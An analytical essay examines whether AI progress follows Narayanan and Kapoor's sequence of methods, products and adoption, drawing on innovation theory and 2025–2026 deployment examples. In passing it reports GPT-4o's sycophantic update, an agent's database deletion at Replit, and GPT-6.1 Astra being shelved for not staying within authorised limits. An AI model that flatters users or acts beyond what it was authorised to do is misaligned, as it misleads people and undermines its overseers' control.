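Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can have sudden social effects. Their guide lists AI companions and the harms of sycophancy among developments that surprised most observers, and they argue that institutions should be ready to react quickly instead of trying to predict everything. They had also noted in their essay that developers miss obvious faults. Sydney, the early Bing chatbot, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Narayanan and Kapoor add that such applications were fortunately not highly consequential.

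The GPT-4o case supports them less well on that last point. Their safety argument relies on society being slow to let AI into tasks where mistakes are serious. That makes sense for a sepsis alarm, which a hospital has to buy and approve. Nobody approved ChatGPT as a counsellor, yet OpenAI found that people were using it for deeply personal advice, more than they had a year earlier. People can gradually start using a general chatbot for high-stakes purposes, and the next upgrade then reaches those conversations as well as the everyday ones.

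However, the same observation supports their wider scheme, because an instant upgrade relies on habits built by slower diffusion. The update could do harm so quickly only because millions of people already trusted ChatGPT with their problems, and that trust had taken a year or more to develop.

### Staged and withheld releases

Developers don't always deploy a new model as fast as they could. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. These voluntary measures restore a little of the buffer that slower diffusion used to provide.

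On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Two days later it began to release the model to a limited set of organisations, with ChatGPT's paying subscribers to follow within days. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Two people can therefore use Astra on the same day and have access to quite different capabilities, so knowing that a model has been released is less informative than it used to be.

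OpenAI then held back the next version, although it could have switched its subscribers over in a day. At the end of September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

This example supports only a limited conclusion. Most users never wanted to attack a computer network, so restricting those functions barely slows the spread of the others, and paying users waited only a short time for the rest of Astra. The company also chose the restriction itself and could decide differently under pressure from a competitor.

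Cost also delays upgrades. In a February 2026 passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the analyst Benedict Evans says that 90% or more of ChatGPT's users don't pay. He says OpenAI wants advertising revenue partly so that it can afford to give them its most powerful models, in the hope that they will use ChatGPT more. For now, many of the billion people in the objection stay on a cheaper default model when OpenAI releases a better one.

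OpenAI also lets businesses that build on its models stay on a specific dated version for a while, so they can test the replacement on their own work before switching. The customers with the most to lose from a sudden change can therefore still choose when to upgrade, while ChatGPT's ordinary users no longer can.

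## Do users finish the invention?

A better model can reach a billion people in a day, but Americans' time savings from AI have grown mainly because people give it more of their work. Users, rather than developers, often think of these new uses. Some economists and sociologists have concluded from older technologies that people keep inventing as a technology spreads, and that much of its value comes from what they invent.

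Nathan Rosenberg argues in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that new technologies usually arrive in a primitive state, when nobody yet knows what they are good for. The steam engine was for a long time used only to pump water out of flooded mines. Marconi expected radio to carry private messages, such as those between ship and shore, and did not foresee broadcasting. Beta blockers came into medicine as a treatment for two heart conditions, and by the 1990s doctors were using the same drugs for more than twenty conditions. Rosenberg therefore thinks Schumpeter misjudged the "mere imitators" who, in Schumpeter's account, follow after an entrepreneur has resolved the big uncertainties by making an innovation succeed.

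Rosenberg, an economist at Stanford, admits that his evidence is anecdotal. He also chose many of his cases from the most important innovations of the twentieth century, so technologies for which no one found a second use are mostly missing. The cases show that users can multiply a technology's value, but not how often they do.

### Learning by using

Engineers at Bell Laboratories admitted that they had underestimated how hard it would be to program electronic telephone exchanges to respond correctly in every situation. They could remove the last faults only by letting the exchanges handle real calls, according to a history that Rosenberg (1982) quotes in *Inside the Black Box*. Rosenberg called the gains from experience with a product "learning by using". For example, maintaining a jet engine after ten years in service may cost only 30% of what it did at first.

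Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, asked why developers can't do this learning in advance. They studied two machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One checked tiny dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. Users had found 27 problems with known causes that were serious enough to repair, and 22 of them had surprised everybody. In one case the placing machine's camera failed on yellow boards. The factory staff knew that boards varied in colour, but the samples they had sent to the developers happened to be green.

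| What the designers would have needed to know | Surprise problems |
|---|---|
| Something true of the factory that they hadn't been told | 5 |
| Something they knew but didn't realise was relevant | 10 |
| A change that the machine's users made or asked for later | 5 |
| A change that other engineers in the factory made later | 2 |

Designers who asked all the right questions could have avoided at most 15 of the 22 problems. The other seven came from things people did after the machines arrived. Operators found, for instance, that they had to adjust component positions far more often than anyone expected. They used an obscure menu command to do it, then asked the developers for a more convenient one. This is a small study of one company, but its developers and users shared an employer. Developers who sell to outside customers would probably miss more.

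Doctors have learned to use chatbots in much the same way. ChatGPT gives them an empty text box, and Scott Alexander and his colleagues found that they could paste in a treatment plan and ask whether it had any red flags. This works because they know the patient and can judge the reply. OpenAI might have guessed the prompt, but a doctor knows better than the company when a second look is worth the time during the working day.

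More users don't always make this learning faster. William Hughes, whom Rosenberg quotes on power stations, argued that building more copies of a new design can't replace years of operating it, because some faults take years to appear. Millions of people can expose an obvious fault in a chatbot within hours, as they did with Grok. But if a law firm stopped training junior lawyers to do research, it might not discover what it had lost until those juniors were due to become partners.

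### Users as inventors

Eric von Hippel of MIT has studied inventive users since the 1970s. He defines users as people or firms who expect to benefit from using a product, whereas manufacturers expect to benefit from selling it. A factory that modifies its own machinery is therefore a user. *User Innovation* (Franke and Lüthje, 2020) reviews surveys from ten countries in which between 1.5% and 9.6% of people had created or modified a product for their own use in the previous three years. At the lowest of these rates, 15 million of ChatGPT's billion users would be inventors. The surveys cover products of every kind, so this isn't an estimate for AI, but it shows that users can try many more things than any laboratory.

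Franke and Lüthje also report that, across 21 fields, users originally developed up to 87% of the most important innovations. Because 87% is a maximum, it's weaker support than it looks for their conclusion that users create most fundamental innovations in many different industries.

Users invent partly because their needs differ too much for a company to serve each of them. Their knowledge is also "sticky", von Hippel's term for information that is hard to transfer. A lawyer may be unable to tell a software company what makes a contract clause look wrong to her, but she can keep rewording a prompt until the model flags the clauses she would.

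Franke and Lüthje call the weakness of user innovation the "diffusion shortfall". Users already benefit from what they invented, so they have little reason to spread it. A paralegal who works out a good way to check citations with AI gains nothing by teaching it to other firms. If her own firm bans chatbots, she has a reason to hide it. Many people may therefore be inventing the same workflow separately.

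Older definitions of innovation would exclude the paralegal's workflow because nobody sells it. Since 2018, the Oslo Manual, the international guide to innovation statistics, has counted a new process as an innovation once somebody brings it into use, even within a household. By that definition she has innovated, although in Narayanan's scheme she is an early adopter.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account allows for this, since they expect early adopters to work out uses for themselves. But then some product development happens in the third stage, so that stage is more than a wait between a finished product and its effects.

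### Changing the model itself

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers calls it re-invention when a user modifies an innovation while adopting it. In a later edition, he observes that past studies had all begun with the first adopter, and urges researchers to also study how innovations come about. He adds that the phases from research to consequences may occur in a different order, and some may not occur at all.

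Re-invention goes furthest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that training produced. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own examples. LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared with researchers, could continue a piece of text but wasn't trained to follow instructions. In 2023, Stanford researchers fine-tuned it to do so and called the result Alpaca. A hospital could similarly fine-tune an open model on its own style of discharge letter without sending patient records to the developer.

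This kind of invention is hard to measure. Counting the modified models on a sharing site would mix models that have new abilities with compressed copies and abandoned experiments. Counting only those that people other than the maker still used a year later would be more informative.

With a closed model, users can change the instructions, documents and tools, but the developer decides how much more they can change. This could matter more as AI reaches cautious users. *Understanding Diffusion of Innovations*, a summary of Rogers's ideas, claims that an innovation succeeds by evolving to suit increasingly demanding and risk-averse people. The model that a court or hospital adopts may therefore be one that somebody has modified for it.

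### Tools that somebody else has to invent

A general-purpose technology depends on inventions in the sectors that use it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg made this part of the concept in the 1990s. Bresnahan's *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* describes such a technology as widely used, able to keep improving, and able to make complementary innovation possible in the sectors that apply it.

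Bell's patent lawyers, for example, at first refused to patent the laser because they thought light waves had never mattered to communications. The laser was indeed of little use to a telephone company until somebody developed suitable glass fibre. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, carried 40,000.

A language model that can't see a firm's files is in a similar position. Before a law firm can use one on its cases, somebody has to write a connector, a program that lets the model search the case files or add a date to the court calendar. Anthropic published a common format for connectors, the Model Context Protocol, in late 2024. A developer can now write one connector for a case-management system and use it with models from several companies.

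Useful connectors make a better model more valuable, and a better model makes more connectors worth writing. But the company that improves the model doesn't receive all the gains that connectors make possible, and connector writers don't receive all the gains they bring to the model. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected both sides to invest too little as a result. A common format makes connectors easier to write but doesn't remove this problem.

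### Innovation during installation

Sometimes the most important inventing happens while a firm is installing the technology. James Fleck called this merging of innovation and diffusion "innofusion" in a 1988 paper on industrial robots, *Innofusion or Diffusation?* He thought it characteristic of "configurational" technologies, which have no overall dynamic of their own and depend heavily on local circumstances and their users. An AI agent that handles a firm's insurance claims fits this description well, because how it works depends on the firm's records, rules and staff. A chatbot on a phone fits less well, since it is much the same everywhere.

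Rothschild and colleagues use the example of a school to show how far such a redesign can go. A teacher first drafts lesson plans with AI ("augmentation"). Later the AI produces the lessons and tests and helps with marking ("automation"). Under "reconstruction", the school itself changes. AI tracks what each pupil has learned, writes the next lesson accordingly and uses the results to update the curriculum, and separate assignments and tests matter less.

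A supplier can sell a school the tools for this, but the school would still have to decide what a grade means, what teachers do all day and who is responsible for mistakes. Rothschild and colleagues see reconstruction beginning mainly in coding. They also warn that firms may get stuck at automation, because it brings gains at lower risk and because systems built around old workflows make a later redesign more expensive. They expect a new competitor to end this eventually, but they offer no evidence of how long that takes.

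Fleck suggested that governments could best support innofusion by helping firms across an industry learn from one another. This would also address the diffusion shortfall, because it gives people a reason to share workflows they would otherwise keep to themselves.

### Uses that developers didn't plan

The telephone began as a business tool, like the telegraph, for exchanging specific messages such as the terms of a contract. Bell's 1876 patent even described it as an improvement in telegraphy. Users turned it into a way of keeping in touch with friends.

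Chatbots have similarly moved from tasks to companionship, with some people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Replika and other companies were already selling AI companions before ChatGPT existed. In a footnote to their guide at AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many people, including themselves, had warned about chatbots and mental health by analogy with social media, but that it was much harder to predict which particular harms would appear. They also note that many people thought AI manipulation of elections was imminent, but that it had not materialised by September 2025.

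People have found unplanned uses for work tools too. Codex is a coding agent, but it can also tidy a spreadsheet or sort an archive because it can open files, run programs and check the results. OpenAI's count of the people who use it outside software doesn't show how many still do so after a month.

### Slow discovery or resistance?

A model's economic value isn't fixed at release if users go on to find new uses for it. GPT-4o, for instance, solved many more programming problems once it had a better scaffold. Beta blockers stayed on the market for decades while doctors found new uses for them, but developers often replace a model within a year or two. Some of what users learn is then lost, such as a trick of wording that the next model doesn't need, though a redesigned workflow is more likely to survive the change.

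It also means that uptake may be slow because people haven't found out what AI could do for them, rather than because they are resisting it. Rogers describes farmers who drove past a hundred miles of hybrid corn in Iowa without noticing it, because they had never felt a need for it.

But people don't always adopt a technology they know about. Rogers cites surveys in countries such as India and Pakistan, where 80% or more of parents knew about family planning and favoured it but only 15% to 20% used contraceptives. He thought this was because contraceptives were hard to obtain or parents feared side effects. American factories also adopted electric power gradually, with the share using it rising from 25% in 1910 to 75% in 1930. The early adopters were mainly new industries building their first plants. Older firms knew about electricity but were reluctant to abandon factories that still worked.

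A firm could find out which explanation applies to its own staff. It could collect the best AI workflows its employees have devised, teach them to half its offices, and compare AI use in the two halves six months later. If use rose and stayed higher in the trained offices, employees had lacked ideas for using AI. If it rose briefly and fell back, they had probably been right that AI wasn't worth the trouble, as free ChatGPT users seem to have decided about slow reasoning models.

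### Does AI make users more inventive?

AI may also speed up this process because it is itself a tool for making things. The investor Brad Feld predicts in *The Premise* (2026) that users will come up with all future software innovations for end users and machines will build them. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School makes the more modest claim that generative AI lets people without expertise take part in innovation.

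The economics favours users. Von Hippel's *Democratizing Innovation* treats the user's choice as an innovate-or-buy decision. Suppose a small program would save an office worker ten minutes a week. If it takes 40 hours to write, she needs more than four and a half years to recover the time. If an AI agent lets her make it in two hours, she recovers the time in twelve weeks. No company would develop a product to save one person ten minutes a week, so many small inventions are worthwhile only when users can make them quickly themselves. AI also reduces the problem of sticky information, since she can try a draft and correct it without explaining her job to a software company.

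Cheap tools haven't always made people inventive. Franke and Lüthje cite projections that the vast majority of consumers would have a 3D printer at home by 2030, but few do in 2026. Most people didn't have enough things they wanted to make, and AI can't fully solve that problem either. Rosenberg thought that finding a human need was often harder than the engineering. Batteries, magnetic tape and earphones existed before Sony's Akio Morita realised that people might want to listen to music while they walked.

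Demirer and colleagues found the same limit in the app stores, where a surge of new apps didn't raise total use. User innovation theory makes this less discouraging, because an app succeeds if its maker finds it useful, even if nobody else downloads it. Store figures don't measure that benefit.

AI therefore probably speeds up user invention most where one person has the problem, builds the solution and can tell whether it works. It helps much less with the diffusion shortfall. The paralegal can now build her citation checker in an afternoon, but she has no more reason than before to tell anyone about it.

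## Does the sequence describe how AI is really developed?

Narayanan and Kapoor's headings go in one direction, from methods to products to use. But users who keep inventing also influence the earlier stages, as do customers who pay for a product or complain about it. Economists and historians have argued for decades about whether any technology develops in a fixed order. Most of that argument concerns the linear model of innovation, which describes technical change as a one-way sequence from research to product to use.

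### Two sequences with one name

Benoît Godin, a Canadian historian of innovation, traces the linear model to research managers and economists who built it up over several decades, among them Rupert Maclaurin of MIT in the 1940s. In *The Linear model of innovation* (2006), he noted that nobody had ever documented where the model came from. Many writers credit it to Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who directed wartime research and argued in 1945 for public funding of basic science, but Godin considers that account false.

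Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, separates two sequences that people often confuse. The research sequence runs from basic science to applied research to development, and describes where inventions come from. The other sequence, which anthropologists developed in the 1920s, starts with an invention and follows its spread.

Anthropologists wanted to explain why societies far apart had similar tools, customs and folk tales. Some thought human minds work alike everywhere and so invent the same things independently. Others thought people rarely invent anything and mostly copy their neighbours. The anatomist G. E. Smith even traced civilisation to a single origin in Egypt. In 1923 Clark Wissler proposed a sequence to resolve the dispute, in which somebody invents a thing and other societies then imitate it. Economists had similar sequences by the early 1950s,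 and Edwin Mansfield's 1968 version (invention, innovation, imitation, diffusion) became a convention.

Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme belongs to this second family. Godin's history also shows that Schumpeter gets too much credit for the sequence. In the 1790s, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had already distinguished making a discovery from putting it into practice, and Schumpeter used the word "diffusion" only once.

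Bronisław Malinowski, unlike some other anthropologists, saw diffusion as more than passive copying. He called it "always a readaptation, a truly creative process", and von Hippel and Rosenberg later found something similar among users of machines.

### The chain-linked model

*An Overview of Innovation* (1986), by the Stanford engineer Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg, is the best-known criticism of the research sequence. They object that the linear model has no feedback. In the model, sales figures never reach the designers, and nobody learns from a failed test. They also think that design is the central activity in innovation, and that engineers mostly work with what they already know. Engineers call for new research only when they can't get an answer from colleagues, published work or outside experts.

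Kline and Rosenberg's "chain-linked model" has five paths instead of one. The AI examples in the table are additions to theirs.

| Path | Kline and Rosenberg's example | A parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| From design through testing and production to the market | An ordinary product line | A company designs, tests and releases a coding tool |
| From users and later steps back to design | Boeing quickly corrected its first misjudgements about the size and range of the 707 | OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o |
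| From design to existing knowledge, then to new research if that fails | A carburettor that mixes fuel and air more finely | Engineers look for a known way to give an agent a longer memory before they commission research |
| Straight from research to a new kind of product | Semiconductors, lasers | The transformer |
| From products back to science | The microscope and the telescope | Graphics processors, built for video games, made large neural networks practical |

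Kline and Rosenberg regard the path from research to product as rare but important, because it can create whole industries. Language models are a good example, so AI looks more linear than most of their cases. But Kline and Rosenberg stress that the first version of a new technology usually has little economic value. In a study of four new processes for refining petroleum, introducing the processes cut costs by an average of 1.5% a year, and later improvements cut costs by considerably more.

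Kline and Rosenberg use the bicycle as an example of innovation without science. When they wrote, nobody had an acceptable theory of why a bicycle with a rider stays upright, but people had been building and improving bicycles for a century. AI developers are in much the same position. They can roughly predict how a larger model will score on the text it trains on, but they can't work out from its design whether it will handle refund requests sensibly. Kline and Rosenberg thought that designers in this position have to build, test and rebuild, and that their success depends largely on how quickly they can do so.

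### Did anybody believe in the linear model?

Rosenberg wrote in 1991 that "Everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead", in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 3873* (2022). The British historian David Edgerton doubts that the model ever existed, and titled a 2004 essay "'The Linear Model' Did Not Exist". In *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons*, he writes that no academic "would be seen dead advocating" the model, but people still write their histories of technology as if it were true.

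*In Defense of the Linear Model* (Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo, 2010) defends a more careful version of the model. It argues that many of the criticisms rest on loose interpretations, and that someone who holds a refined linear model can accept most of the others. In a 2008 draft, Balconi and colleagues had called the model largely a straw man and complained that critics seldom define it.

In one careful version of the sequence, each stage depends on the one before it. Nobody could have built ChatGPT before someone invented a network that could learn from huge amounts of text, however much ChatGPT's users later influenced research. But a stage can take any length of time, and work on it can continue after the next one begins.

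### Four routes from use back to methods

In early 2022, OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that followed instructions. OpenAI took a sample of the requests developers had sent to GPT-3 through its programming interface and paid contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own attempts. It then trained the model on both. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used nearly the same training method for ChatGPT.

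This route can be very fast. In September 2025 Cursor described how it trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept or reject each suggestion. It could release a version, collect the reactions and be ready to train again in about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted its suggestions 28% more often.

But by default OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on data from their business customers, so the conversations that would teach a model most about legal or hospital work mostly stay out of training. The companies can still learn a lot from people who ask for recipes. Data from users can also mislead developers, as it did when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings.

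Customers' payments help to buy the computing power for the next model, but at first most of the money comes from people who expect customers to pay later. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion, and that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. Spread evenly, those commitments would come to $175 billion a year, nearly nine times that revenue. Such plans change often, and the company's reported revenue has more than tripled since then. Even so, the amount a laboratory can spend on methods depends as much on what investors believe about future adoption as on adoption today.

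Kline and Rosenberg give examples of practical problems that produced new science. Edison's lighting system needed a parallel circuit, so he had to pay a mathematician to analyse it. Ludwig Prandtl's work on the flow of air over wings led to a new branch of mathematics. Failures in AI have had similar but more modest effects. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add a test for sycophancy to its pre-release checks. Rabanser and colleagues cite the Replit database deletion, among other failures, as a reason to measure agent reliability.

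OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", and its success was unexpected. The model behind it had finished its main training early that year, so most of what surprised the public already existed. Within weeks Google's management had reportedly declared a "code red", and in April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind.

ChatGPT's success changed the direction of research as well as its speed, because laboratories and investors moved towards chat assistants and the large language models behind them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about herding among researchers, a popular product can speed up work on one method while depriving the alternatives of resources.

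These routes are short partly because one company often works at every stage. In Kline and Rosenberg's account of aviation, better alloys came from metallurgists and better controls from the computer industry, so an airline's needs had to pass through several firms. Anthropic trains a model, builds a coding tool on it and has its own engineers use the tool. Its engineers used Claude Code months before any customer could buy it, so early adoption came before the commercial product, the reverse of the order on Narayanan's slides.

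### Are Narayanan and Kapoor linear?

Narayanan's slides show the three headings in a row, which looks linear, but a few slides later he describes an "adoption – innovation feedback loop", in which adoption limits the speed of innovation. He argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, and he gives self-driving cars as an example.

Steve Newman's account in Second Thoughts centers on the feedback loop between stages. On his reading, each stage needs progress in the one before it, and the earlier stages can advance only through feedback from the later ones. Each round of progress would then have to wait until people had widely deployed the last. O'Reilly also reads the essay's main point as being that adoption sets the pace of technological change. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore not defending the one-way sequence that Kline and Rosenberg criticized.

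The loop complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's claims elsewhere that each stage moves at its own speed and that impact would be slow even if methods could improve arbitrarily fast. If adoption limits progress in methods, the speeds aren't independent, and methods couldn't improve arbitrarily fast. The loop doesn't contradict the claim about impact, because they can say that impact will be slow with the loop and would be slow without it. But they need to say whether the loop includes methods or connects only adoption and products, because only the first kind would slow progress in methods.

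Suppose one round of improvement in some field takes two months of laboratory work and ten months of use by customers, so there is one round a year. If the laboratory work became instant, there would be 1.2 rounds a year. If customers adopted each version twice as fast, cutting the ten months to five, there would be about 1.7. In such a field, faster adoption would improve AI's abilities more than faster research would. A forecast that underestimated adoption would therefore also underestimate progress in methods, and the two errors would compound.

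Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, give this kind of dependence a mathematical form. In their model a technology's level of development, *y*, grows according to

growth in *y* = *r* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*u*)

where *r* is its own growth rate and *u* is the ceiling it can currently reach. The ceiling rises as related technologies develop. When *y* gets close to *u*, growth stops, however large *r* is, and resumes only when the neighbouring technologies have raised the ceiling. Nothing in the equation is specific to methods and products, but if we treat them as neighbours, it describes the loop well.

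Roman and Bertolotti then add supply, demand and investment to their model. Too much investment, or too rapid diffusion between technologies, can produce chaotic booms and busts. For AI, a bust would mean another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse. Fast adoption could therefore speed up the development of methods for some years and then stop it. This is a possibility rather than a forecast, because the model gives every technology the same growth rates and doesn't estimate how close the AI industry is to the unstable range.

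### The loop in 2025 and 2026

If adoption feeds back into the development of methods, slow adoption should have slowed that development. Adoption rose slowly when measured by firms or working hours, but METR's time horizon still grew quickly.

Much of that progress came from training that needed no customers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, and described how it had trained the model. DeepSeek gave an experimental version, R1-Zero, many mathematics and programming problems whose answers software could check, and rewarded it for correct answers. During training, its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Other developers trained models similarly, and extended the approach to simulated computers and websites where an agent can practise a task thousands of times.

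This is learning by doing, which Narayanan says AI now needs, but it happens in a simulation and without adoption. Newman anticipated the objection when he wrote that coding might be easier to develop in the laboratory than other skills.

The next table compares four fields.

| Field | Can software check the result? | Use by paying customers | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Mostly | Little | Fast: systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad |
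| Programming | Largely | Heavy | Fast |
| Legal research | Rarely | Heavy | Better models, but no more reliable products by February 2026, according to Curl and colleagues |
| Designing tests of AI | Rarely | Little | Poor results in METR's November 2026 tests |

In these four cases, whether software can check the work predicts progress better than how many people use AI for it. AI improved at mathematics with hardly any customers, while legal research tools had plenty of customers but did not become dependable. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and someone looking for a different answer could probably find cases to support it. The legal case also concerns products, which depend on more than the model. Still, the progress in mathematics is hard to reconcile with a strict loop in which methods can't advance without adoption.

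Adoption still feeds back into AI development, but more in some fields than in others. Developers learn little from lawyers' use of AI, partly because firms' data stays out of training and partly because a bad argument may take months to fail in court. They learn a great deal within hours from programmers' use. Adoption seems to improve methods most when results come back quickly and developers are allowed to see them. In fields such as law, the feedback loop may still hold AI back, as Narayanan expects.

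Defenders of the loop could also point to revenue. Adoption, measured by spending, was fast, and methods advanced fast too, as the loop predicts. But this doesn't show which caused the other. Better methods attract customers, whose money pays for better methods, and investors had paid for much of the computing power before the customers arrived. A fall in revenue while investors kept funding, or the reverse, would help to separate these explanations, but neither had happened by late 2026.

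Newman also raises the possibility that a system good enough at programming might acquire general skills and then advance in other areas without much feedback from them. So far these skills seem to carry over only partly, since models still do much worse on the METR tasks that depend on judgement. OpenAI's agents have improved quickly at the company's own research tasks, but its researchers also use them extremely heavily, so practice from that use and training in simulation could both be responsible.

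### What is left of the sequence

Narayanan and Kapoor's stages still work as categories for evidence, because a method, a product and its use are different things to measure even if one company works on all three at the same time. Without these categories, it would also be hard to describe which stage feedback comes from and which stage it affects.

The three stages work less well as a guide to policy, such as Narayanan's advice to promote diffusion rather than innovation. Balconi and colleagues argue that the linear model favours no particular policy without further assumptions, and the same is true of the stages of AI progress. If use feeds back into methods, a government that gets hospitals and schools to use AI is also helping to develop the next generation of models, so it can't promote diffusion without also promoting innovation.

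The sequence fails as a timetable because it needs a starting date, and AI has no single obvious one. Kline and Rosenberg warned against treating an innovation as one fixed thing that enters the economy on a particular day, since most important innovations change drastically after their introduction. The comparison with electricity has the same problem. If AI takes forty years to raise productivity, as electricity did, the gain should arrive around 2062 counting from ChatGPT, 2057 counting from the transformer, or 1998 counting from the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958.

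## Could AI speed up its own adoption?

A forecast of AI adoption based on the forty years electricity took to spread assumes that AI will need as much help from people as electricity did. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory it ran in, and an office computer of the 1980s couldn't write a payroll program or teach clerks to use it. AI agents already write software, and a chatbot can explain its own features to a beginner. If AI systems could also redesign a firm, they could do much of the work of spreading the technology, which no earlier general-purpose technology could do. The slow diffusion of earlier technologies would then be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

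People who think slow adoption won't delay AI's effects as it did those of earlier technologies usually combine three claims. The first two are that AI will do the integration work that held those technologies back, and that bold adopters will displace cautious ones. The third and strongest is that a few adopters matter so much that the average firm's speed is irrelevant. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

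### AI as its own installer

Sarma and colleagues describe the optimistic version, which they trace to the 2024 essays of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In this version, highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation, solve the problems of their own deployment and learn on the job, while commercial and geopolitical rivalry pushed everyone to move quickly.

Suppose a law firm asks an AI agent to introduce AI throughout the practice. The agent could write the software connecting it to the firm's case-management system in an afternoon. It could prepare a short course for each lawyer, based on that lawyer's own cases, and answer questions at any hour. It could also go through ten years of bills and work out which kinds of case would have made money for a fixed fee. But the partners would then have to vote on the new fees, and although a better analysis might reassure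 a few of them, it can't give those who would earn less a reason to vote yes.

The agent therefore does most of the labour and leaves the decision to the partners. That could still matter a great deal, because the labour limits how many firms can start. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 engineers, and each spends six months fitting AI into one customer's business. They can serve 2,000 customers a year. If agents cut the engineer's part to one month, the same staff could serve 12,000. A customer who needs a year to retrain staff and get approvals would still need that year, but six times as many customers could do this at once. Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly about how long each organisation takes, so they could be right about that and still underestimate how fast AI spreads across the economy.

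The best examples of AI doing this kind of work come from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Integration involves similar work, since it means finding small faults in unfamiliar code. But Anthropic lists these fixes as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so they didn't save the company four years of work.

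Outside the laboratories, Narayanan and Kapoor report in AI as Normal Technology that the parts of a workflow that AI speeds up are seldom its bottlenecks, because earlier technologies have already produced much of the available gain in those parts. Lawyers could search case law in seconds before language models existed, so an agent that installs a faster search tool improves a step that was already fast.

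### Do bold firms push out cautious ones?

A new law firm can charge fixed fees from its first day and hire people who already work with AI agents, without needing established partners to vote for the change. If such firms grow fast enough, the spread of AI in law will depend little on how quickly older firms change.

Citadel Securities, the trading firm that the blog Offsetting Behaviour was answering, doubts that AI will speed up its own adoption. It argues that markets confuse a technology that can improve itself with adoption that speeds itself up. It expects adoption to level off, as it did with earlier technologies, because integration is costly, regulation follows, and late adopters gain less than early ones. The blogger agrees, but still thinks tiny firms could take large markets quickly. His example is Aella, an independent writer who used Claude to produce data graphics that he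 considers better than any from New Zealand's official statistics agency. This is weak evidence of displacement, because the agency's main job is to collect reliable data, and it doesn't lose funding when someone else makes better graphics.

If the bold firms' sales grow by a factor *A* each year and their rivals' sales by a factor *B*, the ratio of the bold firms' market share to their rivals' grows by a factor of *A*/*B* each year. If firms built around AI start with 2% of an industry's sales, that ratio starts at 2/98 and has to rise 49-fold before they have half the market.

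| Value of *A*/*B* | Years to go from 2% to 50% of the market |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 41 |
| 1.2 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 |

A group of firms that outgrew their rivals by 20% a year would need two decades to take half the market, even though that is very good growth for a firm. To do it in six years, they would have to double their sales relative to their rivals' every year. Some software companies have grown that fast, but law firms and hospitals can't easily do so because they need licences, premises and clients who trust them.

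Cautious firms can also copy what works for bold ones. That would speed up diffusion and slow the displacement of cautious firms, so bold firms might matter more as examples than as replacements. Boldness can backfire too, as it did for the self-driving car company Cruise.

In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Technologik complains that people use "competitive pressures" to dismiss obstacles such as court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition. The complaint is fair, because competition doesn't repeal licensing rules. But Technologik also notes that the laboratories have strong incentives to get their systems permitted and integrated, since that is how they justify their spending. Few earlier technologies had such rich companies pushing every industry to adopt them at once.

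### The adopters that count for Alexander

Most of this doesn't apply to Scott Alexander's argument, because the adopters that matter in the AI Futures Project's scenario are laboratories, governments (especially politicians and their staff) and armies.

He expects laboratories to face the fewest barriers. They face little regulation, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and nothing in particular stops them from using each new model immediately. AI would then speed up the research that produces better AI, and the resulting superintelligence could help overcome barriers elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

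His evidence on governments is thinner. He cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed in 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The survey measures how often people use AI but not what they decide with it. The contracts are about a thousandth of the department's annual budget, and signing a contract is closer to deployment than to diffusion. Air traffic control, Narayanan and Kapoor's example of extreme slowness, is also a government service. A minister's aide can take advice from a chatbot today, but the agency carrying out the resulting policy may still be running software from the 1970s.

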